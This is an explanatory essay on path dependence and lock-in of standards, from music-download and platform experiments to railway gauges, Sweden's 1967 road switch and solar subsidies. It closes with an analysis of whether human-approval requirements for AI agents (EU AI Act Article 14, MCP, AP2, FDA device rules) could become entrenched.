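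In both experiments, the most popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds than among people who chose independently. Success was also harder to predict. For each song, the researchers averaged the difference in its share between every pair of worlds. A song with 5, 3 and 1 per cent in three worlds would score 2.7 percentage points, the average of 2, 4 and 2. The average score across songs was higher than between two random halves of the independent group, and higher still in the second experiment. The worlds had the same songs and similar people, so knowing more about either would not have removed the uncertainty.

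Better songs still did better on average, and the best rarely did badly, but songs in the middle could end up almost anywhere. Watts later wrote in the *New York Times Magazine* that the song "Lockdown" by 52metro ranked 26th of 48 in quality, yet came first in one world and 40th in another. A critic who had seen only the world where it came first would probably have found reasons for its success.

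The second study tested whether a false lead could become a real one. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the apparent popularity of the songs, so that the least popular looked like the most popular, and recorded how 12,207 people responded. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run. The false information also reduced the total number of downloads.

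Salganik and colleagues think that advertising and reviews make social influence stronger in real markets than on their website. But songs differ from standards in a more important way, because nobody needs the same song as their neighbours, and downloading one doesn't prevent anyone from downloading another. The experiments are good evidence that early luck can affect popularity, but they don't show that people get locked in.

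### Do people get stuck in the laboratory?

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan tested this more directly in *The Quest for QWERTY* (2009). Participants played in groups of four, split into two pairs, like buyers and sellers. In each period, everyone chose one of two platforms. A player earned more when more members of the other pair chose the same platform, and less when their own partner did, because the two then competed. The table shows some of the payoffs in one version of the game, after subtracting the platform's access fee.

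| Who else chose the same platform | Better platform | Worse platform |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 1 |
| Everybody | 9 | 7 |
| Both members of the other pair, but not the player's partner | 10 | 8 |

In Hossain and Morgan's experiment, each market lasted 15 periods, and only one platform, usually the worse one, was available for the first five. According to a summary by the Hong Kong university HKUST (2010), 80 people took part, and every market tipped to the better platform. An extract in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) gives the number of markets as sixty. When the better platform arrived late and cost more, it took four periods to reach 90 per cent of the market. Hossain and Morgan concluded that the QWERTY problem is mainly theoretical and not much of a danger in real markets.

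That goes too far, because players in this game could easily escape a bad start. They knew what each platform paid and could switch for free every period. Suppose everyone is on the worse platform when the better one opens, with ten periods left. A player who moves alone loses 6 by earning 1 instead of 7. If the others follow in the next period, that player gains 2 in each of the remaining nine periods, for a net gain of 12. A typist who wanted to try another keyboard in 1895 had much less information and had to relearn a skill.

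The players also agreed about which platform was better. Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011), in *Competing Matchmakers*, found that markets always tipped to the more efficient platform when the platforms differed mainly in quality. When different players preferred different platforms, the two usually coexisted.

Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, showed that a small change in payoffs could upset the result. They repeated the original experiment with 48 Norwegian business students and got nearly the same outcome. Another 60 students played the version above, except that a player who had both members of the other pair to themselves on the worse platform earned 19 instead of 8. This should make no difference to a rational player, who would already have chosen the worse platform in that position. But it made a large difference, as the average shares in the last 15-period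 market show.

| Share choosing the better platform | Worse platform had the head start | Better platform had the head start |
|---|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 93% | 99% |
| One payoff raised | 24% | 51% |

Heggedal and Helland explain this by simple learning, in which people repeat choices that have paid well. A player who has earned 19 on the worse platform tends to go back to it, even though that payoff depends on the partner staying away.

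The head start also mattered under both sets of payoffs. The price of the platform that opened first also differed between the two columns, but Heggedal and Helland found no sign elsewhere that price affected the result.

They say the failures were not like QWERTY. With the raised payoff, players changed platform between periods 27 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent with the original payoffs. The groups failed to coordinate, which is costly, but they weren't locked in, because they almost never settled on the worse platform.

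### Who goes first?

*Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Heggedal, Helland and Joslin, 2016) reports another experiment, which tested Farrell and Saloner's account of excess inertia. Students played 1,913 two-person games, facing a new opponent each time. If both players stayed on the old platform, each earned 7. A player left behind there earned 5. Each player had a number between 0 and 10, known only to them, for how much they liked the new platform. If both moved, each earned their own number plus 2. A player who moved alone earned their number in one version of the game and half of it in the other.

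As in the earlier example with two firms, the least keen players should never move, the keenest should lead and the rest should follow. The followers are players with numbers from 3 to 6 in the first version and from 3 to 7.3 in the second, where moving alone costs more.

Students in this middle range behaved much as predicted, following about nine times in ten when the other player had moved and staying about nine times in ten otherwise. But students moved first less often than the theory predicts. In the first version, players with a number above 7 would gain by moving even if nobody followed, and 92 per cent of them went first. In the second version, even the keenest player would lose by moving alone, and the share of equally keen players who went first fell to 71 per cent.

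Each game had only two players, so nobody had to trust a long chain of others to reason correctly. Larger groups may well find it harder to move. But a single session with 20 students suggested that communication helps. Players could first send each other a nonbinding message, and when both said they wanted to move, they nearly always did.

Experiments outside the laboratory support parts of the theory. In *Promoting Platform Takeoff and Self-Fulfilling Expectations*, Boudreau (2021) invited 16,349 people to join a real new platform and randomly varied what they were told about how many users it would have. He found evidence that expectations shaped who joined early. In *Lock in Effects in OLMs*, Ciotti, Hornuf and Stenzhorn (2023) studied online labour markets, where workers who leave a platform usually lose the ratings they earned there. Their model predicts that platforms can exploit this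 by charging higher fees, and that letting workers take their ratings with them removes the problem. The results of their online experiment agreed with the model.

### Airports, river towns and bombed cities

Cities have increasing returns, because firms and workers benefit from being near one another, and moving a city is expensive. Cities also give researchers many similar cases and a few large shocks, a combination that is rare in the history of technology.

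Redding, Sturm and Wolf (2011), in *History and industry location*, studied Germany's air hub, the airport where most connecting passengers change planes. Before the Second World War, the hub was in Berlin. After partition, East Germany surrounded West Berlin, only American, British and French airlines could fly there from the West, and the hub moved to Frankfurt. If Berlin had been the only suitable place, the hub should have started to move back after reunification in 1990, but the researchers found no sign of this. Frankfurt still handles more than twice as many passengers as Berlin.

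They conclude that the hub could have stayed in either city, and that partition moved it from one stable location to the other. This is strong evidence that a temporary event can have a lasting effect. However, 45 years of partition was not a "small event" in Arthur's sense. Nobody has shown, either, that passengers would be better off with a hub in Berlin.

Hoyt Bleakley and Jeffrey Lin reached a similar conclusion about American towns in *Portage and Path Dependence* (2012). Many towns in the South, the Mid-Atlantic and the Midwest grew up beside rapids, where boats had to stop and people carried the goods overland. The rapids later supplied water power to early factories. Both advantages disappeared long ago, but the towns are still more densely populated than similar places nearby. Bleakley and Lin think increasing returns explain this better than old buildings and railways do. Buildings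 and railways might explain it for a time, but they found little evidence that the towns had inherited unusually large amounts of either for their size.

Evidence from Japanese cities points the other way. American bombing in the Second World War destroyed about half of the buildings in 66 of them. In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Donald Davis and David Weinstein compared about 300 cities, some bombed heavily and others hardly at all. The cities that lost the most grew faster afterwards, and a typical city returned to its earlier relative size within about 15 years. Davis and Weinstein later found that industries also returned to their old locations. Redding and colleagues also cite evidence that the populations of West German cities recovered rapidly.

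Davis and Weinstein infer that geography largely determines where big cities are, while increasing returns affect how much they differ in size. If so, history has little lasting influence. But the cities would also have recovered if the bombing was too small a shock to move people to a different stable pattern. In the earlier example of firms choosing a standard, the remaining firms have reason to switch only after 44 per cent have moved, so if a shock pushed 30 per cent off the old standard, the rest would still be better off keeping it. Bombing destroyed buildings but left roads, land ownership and the survivors' expectation that others would return. Partition changed the rules on who could fly to Berlin and lasted long enough for airlines to build their networks around Frankfurt.

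None of these studies shows that a city or an airport ended up in the wrong place. Guy Michaels and Ferdinand Rauch come closer in *Resetting the Urban Network* (2018), which compares towns in Britain and France after the fall of the Roman Empire. Town life collapsed in Britain but continued in France. When British towns grew again, many were in new places with better access to water transport. More French towns stayed on their Roman sites, so many had no access to the sea when trade by water was very important. The British gained better locations only after losing their towns, so the comparison doesn't show that the French would have gained by abandoning theirs.

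### Markets that stay divided

Arthur's simplest model predicts that one technology will take the whole market. Simcoe and Watson (2019), in *Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering*, think this rarely happens, even where network effects are strong. They know of no systematic count of how many standards such markets have, and they warn that their case studies are not a representative sample. So their evidence shows that markets can stay divided, but not how often they do.

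They explain persistent division with a simple game. Each of two firms gets a benefit *b* from using its own technology, perhaps because it owns the patents, and a benefit *c* if both firms use the same one. If *b* is larger than *c*, each firm keeps its own technology and neither regrets it.

If *c* is larger, both firms want a common standard, but each wants it to be its own. Suppose *b* is 2 and *c* is 4. If one firm gives way, it gets 4 and the other gets 6. In one Nash equilibrium, each firm insists on its own technology with probability (*b* + *c*)/(2*c*), or 75 per cent. The firms then fail to match 62.5 per cent of the time and earn an average of 3 each, less than the 4 a firm gets when it alone gives way. Simcoe and Watson call this fragmentation, and use the incompatible 56K modems of 1997 as an example.

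Sometimes one firm doesn't want compatibility. In the late 1990s AOL ran the largest instant-messaging service, and it repeatedly blocked rivals that found ways to connect their users to its own. The technical obstacles were small, but AOL hoped to profit from the size of its network. In 2001, as a condition of AOL's merger with Time Warner, the American communications regulator required AOL to open its user directory before it offered advanced services such as video. Text messages and social networks later replaced most of these services anyway.

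Standards can also divide a country without rivalry between them. American railway builders in the 1820s and 1830s chose their gauges separately, mostly for local lines, and by the 1860s the country had at least 23 gauges. New lines usually copied their neighbours, so regions formed that each had a common gauge, which changed at the borders. Early choices determined which region had which gauge, so this was path dependence even though no single gauge won. It could also be lock-in, since no railway would gain by changing alone.

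A division like this can be worse for users than settling on the second-best standard, but it isn't always harmful. Simcoe and Watson point out that early variants of the Unix operating system let people outside AT&T, which had created it, make improvements that AT&T was not making.

When one standard replaces another, researchers can estimate the loss caused by delay. Caoui modelled the decisions of cinemas and film distributors during the move to digital projection and simulated what would have happened under other conditions. He estimates that excess inertia reduced surplus by 16 per cent, and attributes 41 per cent of that loss, or about 6.6 per cent of surplus, to network effects. This is a substantial loss, but it came from a late switch rather than permanent lock-in. The figure depends on his model of how the firms would have behaved.

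### When does the worse option win?

History mattered most where the options were close in quality or hard to compare, as with the middling songs and the two German airports. When one option was plainly better and people could try it easily, its rival's early lead usually disappeared. Worse results were more likely when whoever went first had to take a loss, as in the two-person games and the cinemas.

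In laboratory experiments, researchers know which platform is better because they set the payoffs, but participants haven't spent years learning to use the worse one. Cities contain large, durable investments, but it's hard to say which site would have been better. Real technology markets often combine large investments with uncertainty about quality, which makes lock-in hardest to test there.

The laboratory platforms also differed by more than some real rivals do. In Hossain and Morgan's games, a group that settled on the better platform earned 12.5 to 29 per cent more than one that settled on the worse. Most later estimates of the Dvorak keyboard's advantage are smaller, and nobody has yet tested whether a group would leave an established platform for a gain that small.

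## How have entrenched standards been replaced?

Replacing an entrenched standard usually requires either someone who can move many users at once or a way for users to switch separately while staying compatible with the others. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes four ways for a market to reach a shared standard, each relying on different people to coordinate.

| Path | Who coordinates | Main weakness |
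|---|---|---|
| Standards war | Nobody: buyers choose while rival firms court them | Some buyers end up with the losing standard, and others wait to see who wins |
| Standards body | Interested firms, by consensus | Long delays |
| Decision from above | A leading firm, a large customer or a government | The decision may be wrong or self-serving |
| Converters | Nobody has to agree | They often work badly, and a rival may block them |

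Firms often agree on standards through standards bodies. One group of researchers found about 250 compatibility standards in a typical laptop, of which roughly 80 per cent came from such bodies and 20 per cent from individual companies. But a standards body usually can't make anyone adopt its recommendations, and its members tend to favour designs that protect what they have already built. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules, delays grew as the internet became commercial. Standards bodies are therefore better placed to set new standards than to replace old ones.

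### Adapters between railways

American railways tried most of these paths. Puffert (2000), in *The Standardization of Track Gauge on North American Railways, 1830-1890*, traces their different gauges partly to what engineers had learned in Britain. Some copied Stephenson's 4 feet 8½ inches exactly, while others concluded only that the rails should be about 5 feet apart. In Ohio, the promoters of one early line reportedly bought a locomotive from a cancelled order because they liked its whistle. They built their track to fit it, at 4 feet 10 inches, and most of the state's later railways used the same gauge so that they could connect. Other differences were deliberate. The promoters of the Erie Railroad in New York thought a gauge of 6 feet would stop neighbouring lines from drawing away its traffic.

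Puffert simulated this process with a version of Arthur's model in which each railway considers its neighbours' gauge instead of the most common gauge overall. The simulations usually produced a patchwork of regional gauges, similar to the nine regions that existed in eastern North America by the mid-1860s. From an average starting point, a train could reach only 17 or 18 per cent of the continent's network without meeting a different gauge.

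Differences in railway gauge mattered little while railways carried local traffic, but they became expensive when railways began to carry grain and manufactured goods between regions. One remedy was to lift each wagon with a steam hoist and swap its wheels. Gross (2019), in *Collusive Investments in Technological Compatibility*, explains that this was a poor substitute for a common gauge because it required yards full of spare wheels, and the mismatched wagons damaged the track, had to run slowly and could tip over on curves. Canada's Grand Trunk Railway tried adjustable wheels in 1869, but they didn't work well either.

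A third rail, which let trains of two gauges use the same line, was more successful. When Canada's Great Western Railway laid one in 1865 and 1866, two American railways paid a substantial share of the cost because it connected their networks. The Erie finished laying a third rail along its main line in New York in 1878. The more than 20 companies that owned its 1,500 miles of branches could then convert when it suited them, instead of all at once.

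Converters don't always lead to a change of standard, because they also make it easier to keep the old one. The owner of a popular system may also have reason to block them. Farrell and Simcoe give the example of Atari, which built a converter so that its customers could play games made for Nintendo's console. Nintendo blocked the converter by asserting its rights over a chip inside each game.

### Thirteen thousand miles in two days

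Southern railways mostly used a gauge of 5 feet, so close to the standard gauge that there was hardly room for a third rail. A railway that converted alone would have gained little, because a line on the edge of the region would have moved the break in gauge from its northern end to its southern end, and a line in the interior would have cut itself off from its neighbours.

Most of these railways belonged to a cartel, the Southern Railway & Steamship Association, which had fixed freight rates since 1875. Its members agreed in July 1885 to change gauge together, and in February 1886 they set the date. Crews prepared the track and altered some of the rolling stock in the weeks beforehand. All traffic stopped on the evening of 30 May, and over the next day and a half workers moved one rail three inches inwards along 13,000 miles of track. (Puffert counts 15,000 miles, but for all of 1885 and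 1886.) The new gauge was 4 feet 9 inches, which matched the Pennsylvania Railroad's and was close enough to the standard for trains to run on both.

The change was cheap because the roadbed, the most expensive part of a railway, could stay as it was. Gross estimates that the change cost at least $1.2 million in total, or about $90 a mile. One company spent about 1.6 times the annual direct cost of its breaks in gauge, so it would have recovered its money in about 19 months even without new traffic.

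Gross used the cartel's records to find out who gained. Among 52 routes from northern ports into the South, the railways' share of freight rose from 40 to 56 per cent on the shorter ones, at the expense of steamships. Their share didn't rise on the longest routes, where the break in gauge had been a smaller part of the cost. Freight rates hardly changed, and by 1890 total shipments had grown no faster on the shorter routes than on the longer ones. The railways therefore kept most of the savings, although customers who switched from ships presumably preferred the new service.

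Gross argues that the cartel made the conversion possible because it let the railways agree on the change and charge enough to recover its cost. This is plausible but hard to test, since there was no similar region without a cartel. Elsewhere, a single company could coordinate the change. The Pennsylvania Railroad leased several lines in Ohio and New Jersey and then changed their gauges to match its own. In both cases, whoever organised the change could also collect much of the gain.

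A standards body, the American Railway Association, completed the standardisation of track gauge. In 1896 and 1897 it passed a non-binding resolution in favour of 4 feet 8½ inches, and most railways with slightly wider track adjusted it over the next several years. By then they only had to move a rail by about half an inch, and trains could already run on both gauges, so each railway could convert without waiting for the others.

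### Sweden changes sides

In 1963 Sweden's parliament approved a switch from driving on the left to driving on the right, a change no company could have made. It took effect in 1967. Sweden's land neighbours, Norway and Finland, already drove on the right, and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left. Even so, about 83 per cent of voters had rejected the change in a 1955 referendum. Between the referendum and parliament's decision, the number of vehicles grew from about 500,000 to about 1.5 million. It was still rising, so each year of delay would have made the switch more expensive.

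A national commission spent four years preparing Sweden's switch from driving on the left to driving on the right. Workers put up new signs and covered them, painted new road markings and rebuilt junctions. Bus companies bought new buses or moved the doors to the other side, and several cities gave up most of their trams. The government ran a large publicity campaign, which included printing the logo for the change on milk cartons. On Sunday 3 September 1967 the authorities kept most private traffic off the roads during the night. At 4.50 in the morning every remaining vehicle had to stop and cross to the right-hand side, and at 5.00 they drove on.

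Sweden's switch to driving on the right in 1967 cost about 630 million kronor, or 80 kronor per person, which the government recovered through a tax on vehicles. The switch didn't cause the wave of accidents that opponents had feared. Deaths on Swedish roads fell from about 1,310 in 1966 to about 1,080 in 1967, but rose to about 1,260 in 1968, so the improvement probably came from people driving more carefully while they got used to the new rule.

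Farrell and Simcoe think government coordination is least controversial in cases like Sweden's, where everyone gains from having one rule and there is little left to invent or discover. However, it isn't clear that Sweden escaped a mistake. The 1955 referendum was on a joint move, so nobody had to fear switching alone, yet most people voted no. This suggests that they thought the change wasn't worth the trouble, not that they were failing to coordinate. Parliament gave more weight to future drivers, who had no vote in the referendum.

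### Why neighbouring farms must change together

Farmers can control insects with chemicals or with integrated pest management, which relies partly on predatory insects that eat the harmful ones. Puffert summarises a 1996 study by Robin Cowan and Philip Gunby, who found that a farmer's choice depends on what the neighbours do. Chemicals drift from one field to the next and kill the predators. The predators also move between fields, so a farm benefits if its neighbours keep them too. In some places, so many farmers would have to give up spraying together that nobody manages to persuade them all.

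Suppose that farms lie in a row, and that a farm switching from spraying to predators gains 20 if neither neighbour sprays and loses 30 if one does. If 20 adjacent farms switch, the 18 in the middle gain 360 and the two at the ends lose 60. The group is 300 better off, but the end farms will go back to spraying. Their neighbours are then at the ends, so they go back too, and eventually every farm sprays again. The middle farms could prevent this by paying the end farms a little over 30 each, as the American railways did when they helped to pay for Canada's third rail. Alternatively, the switch could include every farm up to some natural boundary.

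Cowan and Gunby also found that a dominant method sometimes loses its hold when new pests arrive or old ones become resistant. This happened in Indonesia, where the government had subsidised most of the price of insecticides for rice farmers. The insecticides killed the spiders and other predators that ate the brown planthopper, while the planthopper itself was becoming resistant. After severe outbreaks, the government banned 57 insecticides for use on rice in 1986, phased out the subsidy over the next few years and trained farmers to look for predators before deciding whether to spray. Insecticide use fell by more than half while rice harvests continued to grow, though the better harvests also had other causes. Later governments paid less attention to the policy, insecticide use rose again, and the planthopper returned in large numbers around 2010.

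### When a new generation makes the old lead irrelevant

Farrell and Simcoe list several dominant firms that lost control of a technology. IBM lost control of personal computer design, and Google replaced AltaVista as the leading search engine. Farrell and Simcoe cite the economist Timothy Bresnahan, who thinks such shifts usually require a disruptive change in a neighbouring part of the system, because a challenger rarely wins by offering a slightly better version of the same thing.

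Their example is Symbian, a phone operating system used mainly by Nokia. Symbian ran about 63 per cent of the smartphones sold in 2007, the year Apple launched the iPhone. Touchscreens and faster mobile networks were turning the phone into a device for browsing the web, and an iPhone could open the same web pages as a computer, so its buyers didn't need the programs written for Symbian. Symbian's existing users also soon became a small part of the market, because annual smartphone sales grew from about 120 million in 2007 to nearly a billion in 2013. By 2010 Symbian's share had dropped to about 38 per cent, and in February 2011 Nokia announced that it would abandon it.

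Nokia moved to Microsoft's Windows Phone, which had come out in late 2010. Microsoft spent heavily on it but failed, largely because app developers had already settled on the iPhone and Google's Android. Two new entrenched systems had replaced the old one, and the period in which a newcomer could get established had lasted only about three years.

A new standard can also reach people's homes as part of another product. Sony built a Blu-ray player into its PlayStation 3, so people who bought the console for its games could also play Blu-ray discs. Many consoles can play games written for the same firm's older models, so buyers give up less when they switch.

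### A niche where the rival can improve

A rival technology that can't yet compete in the main market may survive in a smaller one where the dominant technology doesn't work. Solar power did so for decades. Bell Laboratories demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954, and it was far too expensive to compete with a power station. But satellites can't connect to the grid, and in 1958 the American satellite Vanguard 1 carried solar cells into orbit. In the 1970s people began to use them for navigation buoys and remote telephone equipment, and later for pocket calculators.

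Sales in these niche markets paid for improvements to solar panels. Panels cost more than $100 a watt in the mid-1970s (in 2019 dollars) and less than 40 cents by 2019. On average, the price fell by about 20 per cent each time cumulative production doubled. But the niche markets were too small to bring about the whole fall in price. From 2000, Germany guaranteed a high price to anyone who fed solar electricity into the grid and passed the cost on to electricity customers. Other countries followed, and Chinese manufacturers built much larger factories to meet the demand.

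A niche helps only if it rewards improvements that the main market also needs. Solar cells for buoys and for rooftops both had to become cheaper, so progress in one helped the other. Even then success isn't certain, as the batteries in forklift trucks and milk floats showed.

### When should a government push?

Arthur argued in 1983 that subsidies work badly once one technology has come to dominate a market with increasing returns. His example was a government that wants to keep both road and rail freight healthy by supporting whichever has fallen behind. A small subsidy would not revive the weaker one, and a large subsidy would drive out the stronger.

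The earlier two-technology example shows how narrow the range in between can be. R-agents prefer A by 7, S-agents prefer B by 11, and a technology gains 2 in value for each adopter it is ahead. Suppose A is 20 adopters ahead and the government subsidises everyone who chooses B.

| Subsidy for each buyer of B | What the next buyer does | Chance that B takes the market |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | Chooses A, whatever their type | 0% |
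| 38 | R-agents choose A, S-agents choose B | 50% |
| 48 | Chooses B, whatever their type | 100% |

None of these subsidies keeps both technologies in use. Even the middle one only reopens the contest, which chance then decides.

If a government has a clear favourite, it is far cheaper to act at the outset, as Arthur advises. In this example, a subsidy of 8 to each of the first four buyers, costing 32 in total, would be enough to make B win. Once A is 20 ahead, the government would have to pay 48 to each of 24 buyers, or 1,152, to get the same result.

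When a subsidy is cheap, nobody knows much about the options. Arthur acknowledged this problem and gave the dispute over solar subsidies as an example. If the market in the example is left to chance, it settles on the technology with the higher average payoff 60 per cent of the time. An official who chooses the winner at the outset has to be right more often than that to do better, which may be difficult before anyone has used either technology.

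Arthur considered two ways to encourage people to try neglected technologies without choosing a winner. Early users could receive a limited right to payment from later users. But if the right covers one narrow design, later users will avoid paying by changing the design slightly, and if it covers a whole technology, it will discourage other people from exploring that technology. The government could instead pay for the exploration, although trying many technologies is expensive.

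Governments have sometimes entrenched the wrong choice. Canadian legislators had seen the trouble that different gauges caused in Britain, so in 1851 they imposed a single gauge of 5 feet 6 inches. The Great Western, which wanted 4 feet 8½ inches to connect with American lines, had to build to the wider gauge. By 1872 the Grand Trunk's managers had concluded that the wider gauge had brought none of the technical benefits they expected and had added costs wherever it met another gauge. They converted most of their network over the next year or so. The legislators were right that Canada needed one gauge, but they chose it before anyone knew how much traffic would cross the border.

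*Compatibility, Standardization, and Network Effects* (Gandal, 2002) gives a similar example from television. Japan's government mandated a high-definition standard early, while the United States took longer and let several systems compete. Most industry experts think the American approach produced better picture quality. Gandal adds that firms usually know more than regulators about costs and likely progress, and that the prospect of a mandate encourages them to spend money on lobbying. Governments can also strengthen a technology's lead without intending to shut out its rivals, as happened with Indonesia's insecticide subsidies and American support for light-water reactors.

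These cases suggest that it is safer for a government to pay for trials of several options than to require one. Acting early can still be worthwhile, since Germany's support for solar power was a gamble that helped to make it cheap. Farrell and Simcoe mention a proposal by the economists Luis Cabral and Tobias Kretschmer that if settling on the worse technology would do great harm, it may be best for the government to prolong the contest so that people can learn more. Buyers would then have to wait for the result or risk choosing the loser, as they did with 56K modems in 1997.

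## What could make human approval of AI actions hard to remove?

Rules about who must approve an action, like standards, can outlast the reasons for them because laws, software and jobs come to depend on them. Legislators and engineers are now deciding how closely people must control AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks such as placing orders or changing files. A requirement for human approval may suit today's agents but be hard to remove if later ones don't need it.

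### One order under three arrangements

Suppose a bakery uses an agent to buy flour. Each week the agent checks the stock, compares suppliers' prices, places an order, pays for it and updates the accounts.

In a human-in-the-loop arrangement, a person must approve each consequential action before the system takes it. For example, an agent that buys flour for a bakery can compare prices freely, but it has to ask the owner before it orders or pays. If she is on holiday and doesn't answer, the bakery gets no flour.

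Under supervised autonomy, the agent orders and pays by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If it starts to buy 500 kilos instead of 50, an employee has to notice in time.

Under full autonomy, nobody approves or watches individual actions. The owner may still set a spending limit beforehand and read the bill afterwards.

A business can require human approval for some AI actions and not others. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) recommends full autonomy for routine work such as data entry, human supervision for moderate risks such as content moderation, and human decisions for high risks such as surgical robots. So approval might become entrenched for some actions, such as payments, and disappear for others.

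Human approval would be locked in if a bakery that used AI to place orders could gain nothing by dropping approval while other businesses kept it, perhaps because suppliers refused orders that no person had approved. Even if approval were common, it would not be locked in if the owner could remove it by changing a setting.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The people assigned to oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, override its output and stop it. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the relevant text as of 27 July 2026.

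These general duties don't require a person to approve each action, so a system running under supervised autonomy could comply. The article requires prior confirmation only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule doesn't apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The bakery's agent isn't high-risk, so Article 14 doesn't apply to it.

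To weaken Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission would have to propose an amendment, and the European Parliament and a qualified majority of member states would have to accept it. They have just agreed to delay the article, so an amendment may be easier to pass than this process suggests. The delay was part of the Digital Omnibus, a set of changes that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and that took effect in July 2026. Article 14 had been due to cover high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026, and AI in products already subject to EU safety law from August 2027. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The article's wording did not change.

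In 2025 Britain's Parliament replaced a general restriction on important decisions made solely by machine with a rule that allows most of them, as long as the people affected can ask for a human to intervene.

The European delay came before companies had to comply, so there was little installed base to protect. Change may be harder once companies have trained overseers, bought monitoring software and paid for certification. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA, has already published a guideline of more than 30 pages on Article 14. Firms that have paid to comply might oppose repeal because it would spare competitors the same expense.

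### Consent in agent software

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting AI models to tools. The bakery's supplier could use it to offer a tool that places orders, which the owner's AI app could then use.

The Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) says that an app "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but the lower-case "must" has no formal force, because the document gives such words that force only in capitals. The protocol's *Tools* (2026) page does use capitals, but for a recommendation that there SHOULD always be a person able to refuse a tool's use. It adds that the protocol doesn't mandate any particular way for users to interact with tools. The protocol's maintainers acknowledge that it can't enforce consent.

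The table compares the first versions of MCP and the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a standard Google introduced in 2025, with their 2026 versions.

| | First version | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MCP: the agent uses a tool | The app should ask the user to confirm | No change |
| MCP: an outside service asks the user's AI model to generate text | The user must approve | The maintainers are phasing the feature out |
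| AP2: the agent pays | The user signs the exact purchase; payments in the user's absence to follow later | The user signs the exact purchase, or signs limits within which the agent may buy |

The Model Context Protocol's recommendation has lasted nearly two years, but it would not be difficult to change. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) page describes a formal process in which each proposal needs a sponsor, and the maintainers must keep a feature for at least twelve months after marking it for removal. That delay protects software that depends on the feature, but no software would break if the maintainers deleted the sentence about consent. In the same revision, they made a far more disruptive change by removing the exchange of messages that used to begin every connection.

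App makers can remove the approval step without waiting for the maintainers. The supplier's system receives the same order whether or not the owner approved it, so an app that stops asking for approval remains compatible with every tool. No network effect therefore protects approval in MCP. It persists as a default, which each app maker can change alone.

Payments are different because several parties check the authorisation. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two modes. In the direct mode, the owner sees and signs the final order, such as 50 kilos of flour from one supplier for €45. In the autonomous mode, she signs a set of limits, such as flour only, at most €60, from either of two suppliers and by Friday, and the agent later signs the order. The supplier checks the order against her limits, and the company that holds her card details checks the payment. Both use ordinary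 code instead of a language model. The consent screen must also run without a language model.

In the autonomous mode, an agent acts on its own within limits that a person has approved. The first version of AP2 supported only purchases with the user present and left others to later releases. By April 2026 Google had already added payments in the user's absence, with the example of an agent buying limited-run tickets the moment they go on sale. The rival Agentic Commerce Protocol, from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, also lets agents pay with tokens limited by amount, currency, expiry date and merchant.

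Changing these rules later will involve more organisations. Google has given AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes standards for signing in and authorising payments. The transfer was announced on 28 April (PPC Land, 2026). According to the FIDO Alliance, members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group, while CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a separate group on how agents prove their authority. After any rule change, shops, payment processors and banks would have to update their systems.

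Card issuers could make approval much harder to drop. AP2's first version required every payment message to show the card network and the issuer whether a person was present. If enough issuers declined payments made in a person's absence, or charged more for them, the bakery would lose out if it alone dropped approval. Ordinary card payments offer a precedent, since the shop usually bears the cost of fraud if the card wasn't physically present. AP2 supplies evidence for settling disputes but leaves the liability rules to the payment networks, so the pressure to keep approval depends heavily on what they decide.

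### How a medical device gets past the doctor

American medical device regulation can preserve human involvement even where no rule directly requires it. Makers of moderate-risk devices usually bring them to market by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that each device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which requires the two to have the same intended use.

Early medical imaging software helped doctors read images. The FDA defines one common type as software that draws a clinician's attention to parts of an image and isn't intended to replace a radiologist's review. A company that wants its software to work without a doctor can't get it cleared by showing that it's equivalent to such a product, because the intended use is different. It has to take another route, usually De Novo, which is for new kinds of device. In fiscal year 2025, the standard application fee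 was $162,235 for De Novo and $24,335 for the equivalence route, and the clinical trial usually costs much more than either fee.

IDx, a small American company, took the FDA's De Novo route for a system that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the software decides whether to refer the patient to a specialist, without a doctor reading the images. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, the system correctly identified about 87 per cent of those with more than mild disease and about 90 per cent of those without. The FDA authorised it in April 2018, and the company accepted liability for its performance.

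Later companies could cite the IDx system as the equivalent of their own, and the FDA cleared rival autonomous systems for the same disease in 2020 and 2022. The procedure had favoured software that assisted doctors, but it now made it easier to leave doctors out, though only for this use. Nearly all the AI products the FDA has authorised for radiology still assist a human reader.

The FDA has to authorize each new autonomous use, and a company has to pay for the first trial, which also benefits its competitors. Arthur's early adopters had the same problem. For a rare disease, it may not be worthwhile for any company to go first.

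### Pilots and train crews

Crew rules don't require anyone to approve each of a machine's actions, so they are closer to supervised autonomy than to human-in-the-loop control. But they have kept people beside increasingly capable machines for decades, and they show who defends such requirements.

American rules require at least two pilots on an airliner. Some manufacturers and airlines would like one pilot to fly the cruise alone while the other rests. A 2025 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that there was not yet enough evidence to show this was as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Its concerns included a lone pilot falling asleep or becoming incapacitated. Changing the rule would require regulators on both sides of many international routes to agree, manufacturers to redesign cockpits, and airlines to negotiate with pilots. American pilots' unions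 opposed even a research programme on single-pilot cargo aircraft, and Congress dropped the programme from a bill in 2018.

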